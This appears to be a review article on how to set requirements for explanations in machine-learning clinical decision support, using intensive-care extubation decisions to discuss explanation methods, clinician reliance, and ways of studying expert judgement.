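# Requirements for Explanations in Machine-Learning Clinical Decision Support

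## What an explanation is for when the reader is a clinician

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to them. Older systems used rules written by people. For a machine-learning system, developers supply the measurements and outcomes of many past patients, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical model until its predictions fit those outcomes. The model then takes a new patient's measurements and returns a number, usually a probability.

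That number may reach the clinician as an alert, a line in the electronic record or part of a dashboard. In *Contextual design requirements for decision-support tools involved in weaning patients*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe an emergency-department dashboard that displayed a patient's risk of eight diseases and let clinicians adjust the patient's values to see how the risk changed.

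Many systems show an explanation with their output, meaning information intended to help the clinician judge whether to act on that output. Whoever commissions or approves such a system has to set requirements for the explanation. A requirement states what the explanation must do, for whom and when, specifically enough to be tested. "The system shall explain its predictions" is not a requirement in this sense because almost any display would satisfy it.

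### The decision to extubate

The decision to remove a patient's breathing tube in intensive care, called extubation, illustrates what clinicians might want from an explanation. About 40% of intensive-care patients need a mechanical ventilator, which moves air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe. As a patient recovers, staff reduce the ventilator's support, a process called weaning. Before extubation, clinicians usually run a spontaneous breathing trial, in which the ventilator gives little or no support for 30 minutes to two hours while they watch how the patient copes.

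If the tube comes out too early, the patient cannot keep breathing unaided and staff have to put it back. Jaber, Quintard and colleagues (2018), in *Risk factors and outcomes for airway failure versus non-airway failure*, followed 1,514 extubations in 26 intensive care units and found that 10.4% failed within 48 hours. Between 20% and 22% of the patients whose extubation failed died in intensive care, depending on the type of failure, compared with 6% of the others. Part of that gap must exist because sicker patients fail more often. But Thille, Richard and Brochard (2013), in *The Decision to Extubate in the Intensive Care Unit*, point to some evidence that a failed extubation itself does harm, whatever the severity of the illness.

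Waiting also carries risks, because every extra day on the ventilator exposes the patient to pneumonia and weakens the breathing muscles. Delay is common. In *Weaning from mechanical ventilation in intensive care units across 50 countries*, Pham, Heunks and colleagues (2023) found that 22.4% of patients waited five days or more between meeting the criteria for weaning and the first attempt to separate them from the ventilator. Delay was associated with failure to wean, even after statistical adjustment, though an observational study cannot show that one caused the other. *Bridging the Gap*, a review by Panzuti, Pisani and Nava (2025), reports that about half of patients who pull out their own tubes do not need them put back, which is a cruder sign of excess caution.

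Thille and colleagues give the usual estimate that 10% to 20% of extubations fail, but the rate depends heavily on the patients. *Time definition of reintubation most relevant to patient outcomes* (Tanaka, Shimomura and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of only 3.8% among 48,082 patients in Japan, even though it counted failures up to five days after extubation. Half of those patients had been on the ventilator for less than 18 hours. Without any model, advising extubation for every patient whom clinicians extubated in that population would have been right about 96% of the time. A hospital can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure unless it knows its own failure rate.

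The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A failed extubation becomes apparent within days, but a needless extra day on the ventilator looks like ordinary care because nobody sees what would have happened if the tube had been removed. Clinicians and the people who evaluate a system's advice therefore get much better feedback on extubating too early than on extubating too late.

### Kinds of explanation

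*The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) presents a neural network that predicts whether a patient is ready for extubation. It uses 25 inputs, from age and blood pressure to ventilator settings. Some simpler models, such as a short decision tree, need no separate explanation because a reader can trace the path from inputs to output. A neural network has too many internal steps for a person to follow, so developers have to add a method that explains its output afterwards. A clinician at the bedside mostly needs a local explanation, which covers one prediction, rather than a global one, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

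Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, takes the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Jia and colleagues used a related method, DeepLift, and drew the result as a bar chart, with bars to the right for inputs that favoured extubation and to the left for those that counted against it.

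A counterfactual explanation shows which changes to the inputs would have changed the prediction. One of the York examples concerns a 78-year-old whose score was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 meant "not ready". Changing nine of the 25 inputs lowered the score to 0.17. The changes included lowering the oxygen in the supplied air from 100% to 40%, raising the patient's unaided breaths from none to 24 a minute, and recording a completed breathing trial. This is more concrete than a bar chart, but a clinician could mistake the changes for treatments that would make the patient ready. The altered heart rate (110 instead of 119) describes a patient who has improved, and slowing this patient's heart with a drug would not necessarily have the same effect.

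An explanation by similar cases retrieves past patients. For the same 78-year-old, it might show the closest match in the training data and what happened when that patient's tube came out. Developers sometimes instead retrieve the cases that most influenced the model during training, which need not resemble the current patient.

Explanations can also use clinical concepts instead of raw inputs. The clinician would read that oxygenation is poor and circulation is stable, whereas an attribution chart would list several measurements for each. Developers can build the concepts into the model or look for them inside a trained model. Looking for a concept fails if the model never learned anything that corresponds to it.

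Some explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the complex one, often only for patients similar to the one in question. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple formula to the complex model's behaviour around a single prediction. Another method, Anchors, produces if-then rules, which for this patient might read "if the oxygen setting is above 60% and there has been no breathing trial, then not ready". In both cases, the clinician reads a description of the simpler model. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) warns that this model may misrepresent the complex one for some patients and may not even use the same inputs.

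Finally, a language model can write the explanation as free text, perhaps with citations. For example, it might write that extubation today carries a high risk because the patient still needs pure oxygen and has not yet tried to breathe alone. Doctors are used to reasons in this form. But unless the developers tie the text to how the prediction model works, the explanation may give a plausible argument for the prediction without describing how the model produced it.

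Availability has strongly influenced which explanation methods reach the ward. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that early studies in intensive care mostly used off-the-shelf SHAP or LIME, with little attention to how people would interact with the resulting explanations.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Jia and colleagues start from the purpose of an explanation, which is to help the clinician accept the system's advice for the right reasons when it is correct, and notice and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation succeeds if the clinician and system together do better than either would alone.

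The reasons behind a recommendation matter even when the outcome is good. Suppose the model recommends extubation largely because of the patient's type of admission, and the extubation goes well. A clinician who accepted that advice without seeing the reason has learned to trust a pattern in the model's recommendations that may fail with the next patient.

Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overruling it when it is right. To measure these, experimenters usually record the clinician's own decision before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four combinations that matter.

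| Clinician's first decision | System's advice | Clinician's final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Under-reliance (also "incorrect self-reliance") |

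Two proportions summarise the table. The first is how often the clinician switched when the clinician was initially wrong and the system was right. The second is how often the clinician held firm when the clinician was initially right and the system was wrong. Both exclude cases in which the clinician and system agreed from the start, such as when a consultant had already planned to extubate before the system recommended it, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

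Both proportions are necessary. A clinician who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten. That may well be an improvement, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that it is only compliance, and that the clinician and system together do no better than the system alone. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own observations. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use the term dismissal bias for the opposite tendency, which leads people to ignore alerts.

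A persuasive explanation can fail to meet this goal, because it can win the clinician's agreement whether or not the advice is sound. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered diagnostic questions with the help of a language model that displayed citations. When the citations appeared to support the model's answer, physicians were more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to resist incorrect advice. A hospital that measured only how often physicians took the advice would have counted both effects as success.

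An explanation should help a clinician tell good advice from bad, so it should sometimes make the clinician more doubtful. Reassurance that raises confidence by the same amount for every patient does not help with this. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to rely on a system, from reliance, what people actually do. A survey in which doctors report that they find the explanations trustworthy is therefore weak evidence that the explanations work. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, likewise treat well-judged reliance as the purpose of transparency, and caution that adding explanations does not reliably produce it.

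Engineers need explanations to find faults in a model, but the same explanations may not serve a doctor. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, recount a well-known case in which a pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had tended to send patients with lung disease straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. But the model was meant to estimate risk before treatment, to help decide whom to admit, and the pattern was dangerous for that purpose. An attribution chart showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have described the model faithfully, and an engineer could have used it to find the fault. A doctor in the admissions unit would have needed to know where the pattern came from. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues therefore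 want to ask how doctors and patients can understand a model's clinical implications, instead of asking how the model works.

### Clinician and system as one unit

If the aim is a better joint decision, researchers need to study the clinician and the software as a pair, because measuring the software's accuracy and the clinician's skill separately does not show how they perform together. This follows the idea of a joint cognitive system, which dates from the 1980s and treats a person and a tool as a single unit that carries out a task in a particular setting.

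Amann and colleagues examine software used by Copenhagen's emergency line that analyses calls as they happen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests unaided. On recorded calls, the software detected more of them, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share of arrests than dispatchers without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately. Amann and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms had undermined trust, and that dispatchers could not judge an alert without knowing what in the conversation had triggered it. Both suggestions are plausible, but the trial did not compare alerts with and without explanations, so we cannot tell from it whether an explanation would have helped.

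An explanation that shows what went into a prediction can also help a clinician notice what was left out. Jaber and colleagues found that copious secretions roughly quadrupled the odds that an extubation would fail because the patient could not keep the airway clear, and that the lack of a strong cough also raised the odds of failure. The York model's 25 inputs include neither cough nor secretions, but a nurse who has been suctioning the patient all night knows about both.

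### Salience, timeliness, support and dilution

Jia and colleagues derive four requirements from their goal, including that the information be salient and timely. Both terms need precise definitions before anyone can test whether information meets this requirement.

Salience is the property of showing the information that matters to this decision about this patient, and little else. In everyday use the word often means "eye-catching", but that is a property of the display. A heart rate in flashing red is eye-catching even if it has no bearing on extubation, and a fact that does have a bearing is salient even if it is badly presented in small grey type. Salience in this sense is also different from what a "saliency map" shows. A saliency map is a form of feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a network's output, whether or not they matter clinically.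 If a network had learned to recognise sick patients by a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, an accurate saliency map would highlight the label, which would be useful to an engineer but is of no clinical interest.

An explanation is timely if it arrives when the clinician can still use the information and is ready to weigh it. It comes too late if the team has already removed the tube, and a consultant is not ready to weigh it while resuscitating the patient in the next bed.

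The amount of support is how much of the clinician's judgement the system takes over. A system might only gather the relevant measurements, or it might go as far as recommending extubation and giving reasons for it. With too little support, the clinician gains nothing over reading the chart, but too much may leave no independent judgement to catch the system's errors.

Showing more information can also be risky because of the dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant or weak evidence makes people's judgement less extreme than the strong evidence warrants. For example, a weak cough and heavy secretions are together strong reasons to leave a patient's breathing tube in. If the screen also shows the patient's weight, ethnicity and type of admission, a clinician who takes it all in may be less worried than the cough and secretions justify, even if the added details are correct and do not offset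 the danger.

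## Studying how clinicians make the decision

Before a hospital can require an explanation to show what matters to an extubation decision, it has to find out what clinicians use to make that decision. Simply asking them is unreliable. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, repeats a story about a radiologist famous for his diagnostic skill. When someone asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a cancer that had spread, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" Other experts list dozens of factors with an elaborate reason for each, but Slovic warns that such lists may not match what the expert does.

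Researchers have tried to get around this by asking an expert to judge many cases and inferring from the answers what the expert based them on, or by interviewing and observing experts with more structured methods.

### Few cues, taken in as groups

A cue is a piece of information about the patient that changes the clinician's judgement. Jia and colleagues cite James Shanteau's 1992 review of research on expertise for the finding that experts in many fields use only a few cues. In their two medical examples, radiologists used two to six cues and pathologists used one to four.

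The figure for radiologists comes from an experiment published in 1968 by Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer. Nine radiologists judged from seven possible X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. A radiologist who used six signs was using nearly all the information available, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many cues a doctor would use with a whole patient record. The figure for pathologists comes from a 1974 study by Hillel Einhorn. Jia and colleagues conclude that experts differ from novices in the type of information they use, not the amount.

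Experts also group information. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a board for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild the position from memory. A master replaced many more pieces than a beginner if the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all of that advantage if the pieces were placed at random. The master recognised familiar groups of pieces and remembered each group as one unit, or chunk. An intensive-care consultant may take in the oxygen setting, the oxygen level in the blood and the ventilator pressure together, as "oxygenation". Experts have more chunks than novices, and their chunks are larger and more abstract.

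Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount that Simon came to define intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. That would explain the radiologist's answer, since a person can recognise a pattern without being able to list its parts. Chunking also makes any count of cues somewhat arbitrary. A consultant who thinks "oxygenation is fine, but the cough is weak" has used two cues or four, depending on whether the researcher counts chunks or measurements.

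Jia and colleagues take a fuller account of expertise from Rosen and colleagues, who list nine mechanisms. Experts are closely attuned to cues and their context, know more and organise their knowledge differently, recognise patterns, assess situations better, have specialised memory for their field, and monitor their own thinking. They also perform small steps automatically, seek feedback that helps them diagnose their mistakes, and practise deliberately under guidance. Jia and colleagues consider the first six mechanisms most relevant to explanations and condense them into five habits: using cues from the context, selecting information, chunking it, recognising patterns, and reflecting on the decision.

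Consultants get so little feedback on extubating too late that even experienced ones may share a habit of excess caution. A faithful study of their decisions would record that habit along with their skill, which is a reason to be wary of studying experts at all.

### Policy capturing

Policy capturing infers a person's rule for judging from their judgements. The researcher collects a clinician's judgements of many cases, then uses regression, a statistical method, to find the weights for each piece of case information that best predict those judgements. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) made an early case for describing clinicians this way. A paramorphic formula reproduces the judgements without necessarily copying the mental steps behind them.

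Researchers usually invent the cases so that they can vary each fact independently. In real records, a patient with poor oxygenation also tends to have a fast heart rate and a long stay, so it is hard to determine by regression which of these influenced the clinician.

In an invented example, a consultant says she considers ten factors before an extubation. A researcher writes 128 short cases in which each factor is either favourable or unfavourable, in balanced combinations, and the consultant rates each patient's chance of a successful extubation from 0 to 100. Regression then produces a formula in which a patient with every factor unfavourable gets a rating of 10, and each favourable factor adds the points shown below.

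| Item the consultant named | Points added if favourable | Share of the variation in her ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of cough | 24 | 36% |
| Amount of secretions | 20 | 25% |
| Alertness | 16 | 16% |
| Oxygen setting | 6 | 2% |
| Breathing rate | 4 | 1% |
| Days on the ventilator | 4 | 1% |
| Heart rate | 2 | under 1% |
| Blood pressure | 2 | under 1% |
| Age | 2 | under 1% |
| Fluid balance | 0 | 0% |

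Cough, secretions and alertness account for 77% of the variation in her ratings, and the other seven items together for about 5%. The formula gives a patient 70 if only those three are favourable, and 30 if only the other seven are. The remaining 18% of the variation is not explained by the formula and includes inconsistency from one case to the next. The last column exaggerates the contrast between large and small influences, because the share of variation grows with the square of the points. For example, the oxygen setting moves her rating a quarter as much as the cough does, but its share of the variation is a sixteenth as large.

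Slovic followed this procedure in his own study of two stockbrokers. He asked one broker for the fewest factors he could comfortably base a recommendation on. The broker chose 11, including dividend yield and the trend in trading volume. Slovic used these factors to describe 128 imaginary companies, and both brokers rated each company on a nine-point scale from "strong recommendation not to buy" to "strong recommendation to buy". Each broker took about ten hours.

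Only six of the 11 factors had a statistically significant independent effect on the first broker's ratings, and seven did on the second's, although the first broker had picked every factor and given a rationale for each. He had also recruited the second broker as someone with a similar approach, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Similarly, if a hospital captured one consultant's policy and built an explanation around it, the explanation might not fit how the consultant on the next shift makes decisions.

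Experts often say that they interpret one fact in light of another. Heavy secretions, for instance, may matter little if the patient has a strong cough but a great deal if the cough is weak. A formula that only adds up points cannot represent this, so researchers include extra terms for combinations of cues. Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer found that such combinations had only a slight overall influence on the radiologists' diagnoses. For the two brokers, combinations accounted for 7% and 5% of the variation, but Slovic argued that this measure understates their influence. Measured by how far they moved the average rating, combinations made up 27% of all effects for the first broker and 19% for the second. Slovic then showed the first broker graphs of three combinations and asked him to explain them, which the broker did fluently. In one, rising trading volume counted in favour of a stock whose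 price was rising and against one whose price was falling.

A captured policy describes what an expert does, but not whether it is right. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* describes the lens model, a framework for checking this. Researchers measure how strongly each cue correlates with the doctor's judgement and, if the patient's true condition is known, with that condition. They can then compare the doctor's weights with the correct ones. For extubation, this would require real cases with known outcomes, which exist only for patients who were extubated.

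### Counting cues without undercounting them

In most policy-capturing studies, researchers count a cue as used if its weight is statistically significant. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) shows that this undercounts cues because, with few cases, the data may be too weak to rule out a weight of zero even for a cue that the expert does use.

With 128 cases, six of the invented consultant's ten items would pass the usual test. With the same weights and inconsistency but only 32 cases, just cough, secretions and alertness would pass. The researcher would then report that she uses three cues, although she uses the same nine in both versions.

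Something similar seems to have happened in a study of livestock judging that Beckstead re-examined. Seven expert judges rated the breeding quality of young female pigs in two experiments with the same 11 candidate cues. They appeared to use an average of 10.1 cues when they rated 128 written descriptions, but only 0.9 when they made 16 judgements from photographs. The original researchers attributed the difference to how characteristics correlate in real animals. Beckstead found that many cues were more strongly related to the judgements in the photograph experiment than in the written one, but the photograph experiment had too few cases for the statistical test to detect these relationships.

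The threshold also affects how many cues are identified. In a study of 26 psychiatrists deciding whether to prescribe the antipsychotic haloperidol on the basis of eight symptoms, the average was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 cues, depending on which of three conventional thresholds the researchers applied. A study of 40 doctors' prescribing decisions found between zero and five significant cues per doctor, but each doctor judged only 20 cases.

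The claim that experts use few cues therefore deserves some caution. A handful of cues probably do account for most of a typical judgement, as in the invented example, but it is much less certain that experts ignore the rest. A designer who removed everything outside the top three could remove a cue that decides an unusual case. Beckstead recommends reporting how likely the test was to detect a real effect. He thinks the best test of a captured policy is whether it predicts the same person's judgements of new cases.

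Undercounting also distorts the evidence on whether experts know their own cues. Researchers have usually compared the regression weights with weights that the experts state, for example by dividing 100 points among the cues. In these comparisons, people tend to show poor insight and report using more cues than the regression detects, but they may really be using some of the extra cues. Insight also varies between individuals. The first of Slovic's brokers stated weights very close to the calculated ones, while the second was less accurate.

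People may also recognise their own policy more easily than they can state it. In two experiments by Reilly and Doherty, students tried to pick out their own weights from a set that included other people's. Seven of 11 succeeded in the first experiment and 35 of 77 in the second. Harries and colleagues found that doctors could also do this, about ten months after making the prescribing decisions. But in the student experiments, cues that failed the significance test appeared as zeros, and most of the students said they had used the pattern of zeros to find their own set. The doctors saw significant cues as darker bars, which may have helped them in the same way. It still seems worth showing clinicians their captured policy and asking what looks wrong, as Slovic did with his graphs, because they may be able to correct a list they could not have written themselves.

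A problem that is harder to solve is that the researcher gives the clinician every fact. A clinician who reads "weak cough" in a written case doesn't have to notice the sign. At the bedside, somebody has to hear the cough, judge it weak and tell the person making the decision. Studying that part of the work requires other methods.

### Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview and observation methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide while doing a task. Typically, an interviewer asks an expert to divide the task into steps, then asks what they look at in each step, what they compare it with, and what would change their mind. The result is a list of steps with the information and thinking each requires.

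Hughes and colleagues used this approach, combined with an analysis of the workplace, to study weaning in English intensive care units. They held one-hour online interviews with three doctors: two consultants and a senior registrar in the last year of training. They also selected five papers from an initial 767 search results and added published guidance that the doctors recommended, including a randomised trial of weaning protocols.

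From these they described nine steps in three stages:

1. Assess whether the patient is ready to start weaning.
2. Reduce the ventilator's support.
3. Reduce sedation.
4. Assess how the patient is responding.
5. Reach the point where the patient breathes spontaneously, with little or no support.
6. Assess whether the patient is ready for extubation.
7. Run a spontaneous breathing trial.
8. Assess the result of the trial.
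9. Remove the tube or, after repeated failures, perform a tracheostomy, which places a breathing tube through the front of the neck.

The first five steps prepare the patient, the next three assess readiness, and the last is the extubation itself. In practice, staff adjust the ventilator and the sedation in parallel and may repeat steps two to four many times. A patient who deteriorates goes back to the last step at which they were stable, and one who is doing well may skip the breathing trial. Predicting who will wean easily is also hard. According to one source, about 70% of ventilated patients pass the trial and come off the ventilator at the first attempt, while another reported that nearly half failed their first trial.

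For the sixth step, the researchers listed what clinicians may consider. Many of the items are measurements with thresholds, such as a heart rate of at most 140 beats a minute, a breathing rate of at most 35 breaths a minute, and an oxygen saturation above 90% on air containing no more than 40% oxygen. The list groups them under headings such as "adequate oxygenation" and "adequate pulmonary function". These headings resemble chunks, but they come largely from published criteria, and nobody tested whether consultants remember the measurements in those groups. Other items need a person's judgement: whether the cough is adequate, whether secretions are excessive, and whether the patient is cooperative and free of pain. Besides facts about the patient, the list includes staffing and the time of day.

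Hughes and colleagues sorted the mental tasks in each step to find which steps demand the most thought. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education with six types of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating a decision. They listed 24 mental tasks for assessing readiness and 11 for assessing the result of the breathing trial, but only two for starting the trial. To assess readiness, a consultant recalls the patient's data from roughly the past 48 hours and what the data should look like in a patient who is ready. The consultant then does much the same for the ventilator, the sedation pump and the patient's appearance, talks to the nurse, and considers how busy the unit is. Finally, the consultant looks for conflicts among all these observations, decides, and checks the decision.

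Hughes and colleagues conclude that the assessment steps carry the heaviest mental load, so a decision support system could help most there. This is plausible, but they inferred the load from the number and variety of tasks in a written description and did not measure any clinician's workload. A task that takes a consultant half a second counts as much as one that takes ten minutes. Experts also perform many small steps automatically, so a long list of tasks may describe a novice's effort better than a consultant's.

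The researchers did not watch anyone wean a patient either, and they acknowledge that this prevented them from analysing clinicians' specific strategies. A designer can learn from their list what a consultant might consider, but not which items would change a particular consultant's mind or by how much. Policy capturing measures this, so the two methods work best in sequence. Interviews identify the candidate cues, and researchers then estimate the weight of each cue from clinicians' judgements of cases.

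### Work domain analysis

Work domain analysis describes the purposes, resources and constraints of a workplace, independent of any one event. These include whatever affects every extubation on a unit, such as who is present at six in the evening. One of its main tools, the abstraction hierarchy, describes the workplace at five levels. The levels above an item show why it is there, and the levels below show what it depends on. Hughes and colleagues produced the following hierarchy for weaning.

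| Level | What it contains for weaning |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Maintain the quality and safety of care; improve the patient's health; minimise discomfort |
| Priorities | Achieve spontaneous breathing; minimise time on sedation, time on ventilation, risk of reintubation and time in intensive care |
| Functions | Assess the patient; adjust ventilation; adjust sedation; run a breathing trial; extubate or perform a tracheostomy |
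| Processes | Location of staff; availability of staff and observations; patient information; equipment settings |
| Objects | Staff; observations of the patient; electronic record; sedation pump; ventilator |

Staff change the ventilator's settings, for example, to run a breathing trial, which helps to minimise the risk of reintubation and so serves the patient's health. The hierarchy also shows where priorities conflict. Deep sedation keeps a patient comfortable but prolongs the stay, and leaving the tube in avoids reintubation but means more time on the ventilator. A system that predicts only whether an extubation will succeed covers one of the five priorities, so a clinician can reasonably overrule a correct prediction for the sake of another priority.

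The second tool is a map of information flow, which records who learns what, from whom, and when. The doctors Hughes and colleagues interviewed said that a unit typically has three ward rounds a day. A consultant usually leads the morning round and sets goals for each patient. Staff check progress at midday, with or without the consultant, and review the day in the evening, usually with a consultant leading again. A junior doctor may lead another round at night. Many patients improve substantially between rounds but may have to wait until the next one for a decision to move them on. The wait is probably shorter where each patient has their own nurse, as in the UK, because the nurse can call the consultant between rounds.

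Some of the most useful information is not in the electronic record. Nurses see how well a patient coughs and how responsive the patient has become since staff reduced the sedation. Physiotherapists, who help patients clear their lungs, can report a weak cough or heavy secretions. In such patients, an extubation may go well at first, then fail rapidly as secretions build up. Consultants also look at the patient in person, which they call "eyeballing the patient".

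Staffing also affects the decision. Clinicians rarely extubate overnight, and if the unit is busy or evening is approaching, a consultant may wait until the next round to extubate a patient who appears ready, so that enough staff are there to watch for trouble. Past records will show this patient as still on the ventilator, so a model trained to imitate past decisions may learn that the patient was not ready, even though the consultant waited because of staffing.

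The consultant has the final say, but several people contribute to the decision. A senior nurse may use their own judgement to carry out a fairly vague instruction. Physiotherapists temporarily change a patient's breathing support during treatment, and in some units they largely run the weaning of patients with a tracheostomy. Consultants differ in how much risk they will accept, so whether a patient's tube is removed might depend on which consultant is in charge.

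### From the findings to a design

Hughes and colleagues turned their findings into seven design requirements for any system that supports weaning.

| Finding | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Nurses, physiotherapists and doctors all take part | Be usable by staff with different roles and experience |
| One person decides and others carry out the decision | Make clear who is responsible for using it, and when |
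| Staff adjust ventilation and sedation in parallel | Use information about both in combination |
| Clinicians compare the patient's current state with earlier ones | Take account of the patient's trajectory |
| Patients change between rounds and across shifts | Alert staff to changes in the trajectory |
| Weaning too fast can exhaust or distress a patient | Take account of pain and stamina |
| A safe extubation needs enough staff on hand | Take account of the time of day and staffing levels |

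Most of these concern the whole system, and only some bear directly on the explanation. Hughes and colleagues infer from the first that a system may need to give a nurse and a consultant different explanations, and should make clear that it is doing so. The fourth implies that an explanation needs more than a single set of current values. A patient who looks stable now but was unstable yesterday differs from one who has been stable for two days, but an explanation that listed only this morning's measurements would make them look alike.

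To meet the fourth requirement, the researchers suggest a temporal convolutional network, a type of neural network that processes measurements in time order. In their example, the network receives the past 12 hours of vital signs. However, the study reports that consultants typically think back over about 48 hours, so a designer who copied the example would leave out three quarters of that period.

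Taking account of staffing could also make a system's output harder to interpret. If the system combined the patient's condition and the state of the unit into one readiness score, a consultant who saw a low score at seven in the evening could not tell which of the two had lowered it. An explanation would have to show them separately, because a consultant can call in another nurse but cannot speed up a patient's recovery.

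None of the seven is yet specific enough to test, and Hughes and colleagues offer them only as a starting point. The evidence behind them is also thin. All three interviewees worked in the National Health Service and were recruited through the contacts of the team's practising clinician. They worked in different hospitals, which helps a little, but three people are too few to show how much practice varies. The researchers advise caution about applying the results outside the UK, where units may have fewer nurses per patient and give nurses less say over the ventilator.

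The most serious gap in the study is that Hughes and colleagues interviewed no nurses or physiotherapists. They focused on consultants because consultants make the final decisions. When they screened the literature, they also removed papers written from the perspective of one group of staff, such as nurses. Yet one of their main findings is that consultants depend on what nurses and physiotherapists observe. The study therefore describes those observations as they reach the consultant, and cannot show what a nurse notices first, what makes a nurse call the consultant before the next round, or what gets lost at shift handover. A hospital that repeats the study should also interview bedside nurses and physiotherapists, and spend some time watching them work.

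## Studying how clinicians explain decisions to each other

A consultant who decides to leave a tube in has to tell the nurse, the junior doctor and often the family why. Clinicians explain decisions like this many times a day, so the way they do it is an obvious model for the explanations a decision-support system gives them. Philosophers and psychologists have described what listeners expect of an explanation, and interviews with intensive-care staff give some evidence of how clinicians explain decisions in practice.

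### Grice's maxims

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what listeners expect. His cooperative principle is that speakers should contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists four categories of more specific rules, or maxims. The invented replies below are a night nurse's answers to a consultant who has asked whether a patient's tube can come out.

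| Maxim | What it asks for | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | As much information as the listener needs, and no more | "She passed the breathing trial, but her cough is weak and she needs suction every hour." | "I wouldn't." Or every reading since midnight. |
| Quality | Only what the speaker believes and has evidence for | "The cough sounded weak, but I've only heard it once since we cut the sedation." | "Her cough's fine," from someone who hasn't heard it |
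| Relation | Relevance | "She can't clear her own secretions." | "Her wrist fracture is healing well." |
| Manner | Clarity, brevity and order | "Oxygen fine, breathing fine, cough not good enough." | "There's an element of suboptimal clearance, relatively speaking." |

The maxims can conflict. If the consultant asks whether the patient will cope overnight, the nurse may have to choose between a vague answer and a guess. Only the principle itself mentions timing, so a remark can satisfy all four maxims and still come too late, after the tube is out.

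Grice was mainly interested in what listeners infer beyond the words. In his example, someone tells a driver who is low on fuel that there is a petrol station around the corner. The driver infers that it is open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. The speaker can cancel that inference by adding "but I don't know whether it's open".

Clinicians rely on such inferences constantly. If the consultant asks what is preventing a patient's extubation and the nurse replies "she's still drowsy", the consultant will assume that the nurse has no worries about the cough, so a nurse who hasn't checked it needs to say so. A consultant may draw the same inference when cough is missing from a chart of the York model's reasons, but that inference is unfounded because the model has no information about cough.

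Readers also infer causes from explanations. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. A colleague who gave the same explanation might well mean that, but a feature attribution shows only that the blood pressure reading raised the model's score.

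### Why this rather than that

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first main finding is that people ask for explanations with a contrast in mind. "Why is she still on the ventilator?" may mean "rather than extubated yesterday, as we planned", and the answer is that she failed the breathing trial. The same question may mean "rather than having a tracheostomy", in which case the answer is that the team still expects her to manage without one.

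The person asking often leaves the contrast unstated, so whoever answers has to infer it. But the contrast also makes the answer shorter. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases and can leave out causes they share.

Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead select a few causes in a biased way. Explanations are social too, in that the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe. A consultant might just say "weak cough" to a colleague, but explain to a student why a weak cough matters.

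Research has also found that people find statistical reasons unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them. A listener told that "a third of patients like her fail" will still want to know why, whereas "she can't clear her secretions" gives a cause. The statistic, though less satisfying, may still be more useful to a consultant who has underestimated how often such patients fail.

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians reported that feature attributions improved their understanding of the model slightly more than counterfactuals or rules did, although Miller's first finding seems to support counterfactuals, which show what would have led to the other prediction. The gap was 0.18 points on a scale where individual ratings typically varied by about a point, and clinicians who understand a model better may not make better decisions with it. Still,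 the result is a reason not to derive a format directly from theory. Counterfactuals may have scored lower because the software chooses the contrast. A counterfactual for "not ready" shows what a ready patient would look like, but the consultant may want to know why the score is worse than yesterday's.

### Handover, ward rounds and second opinions

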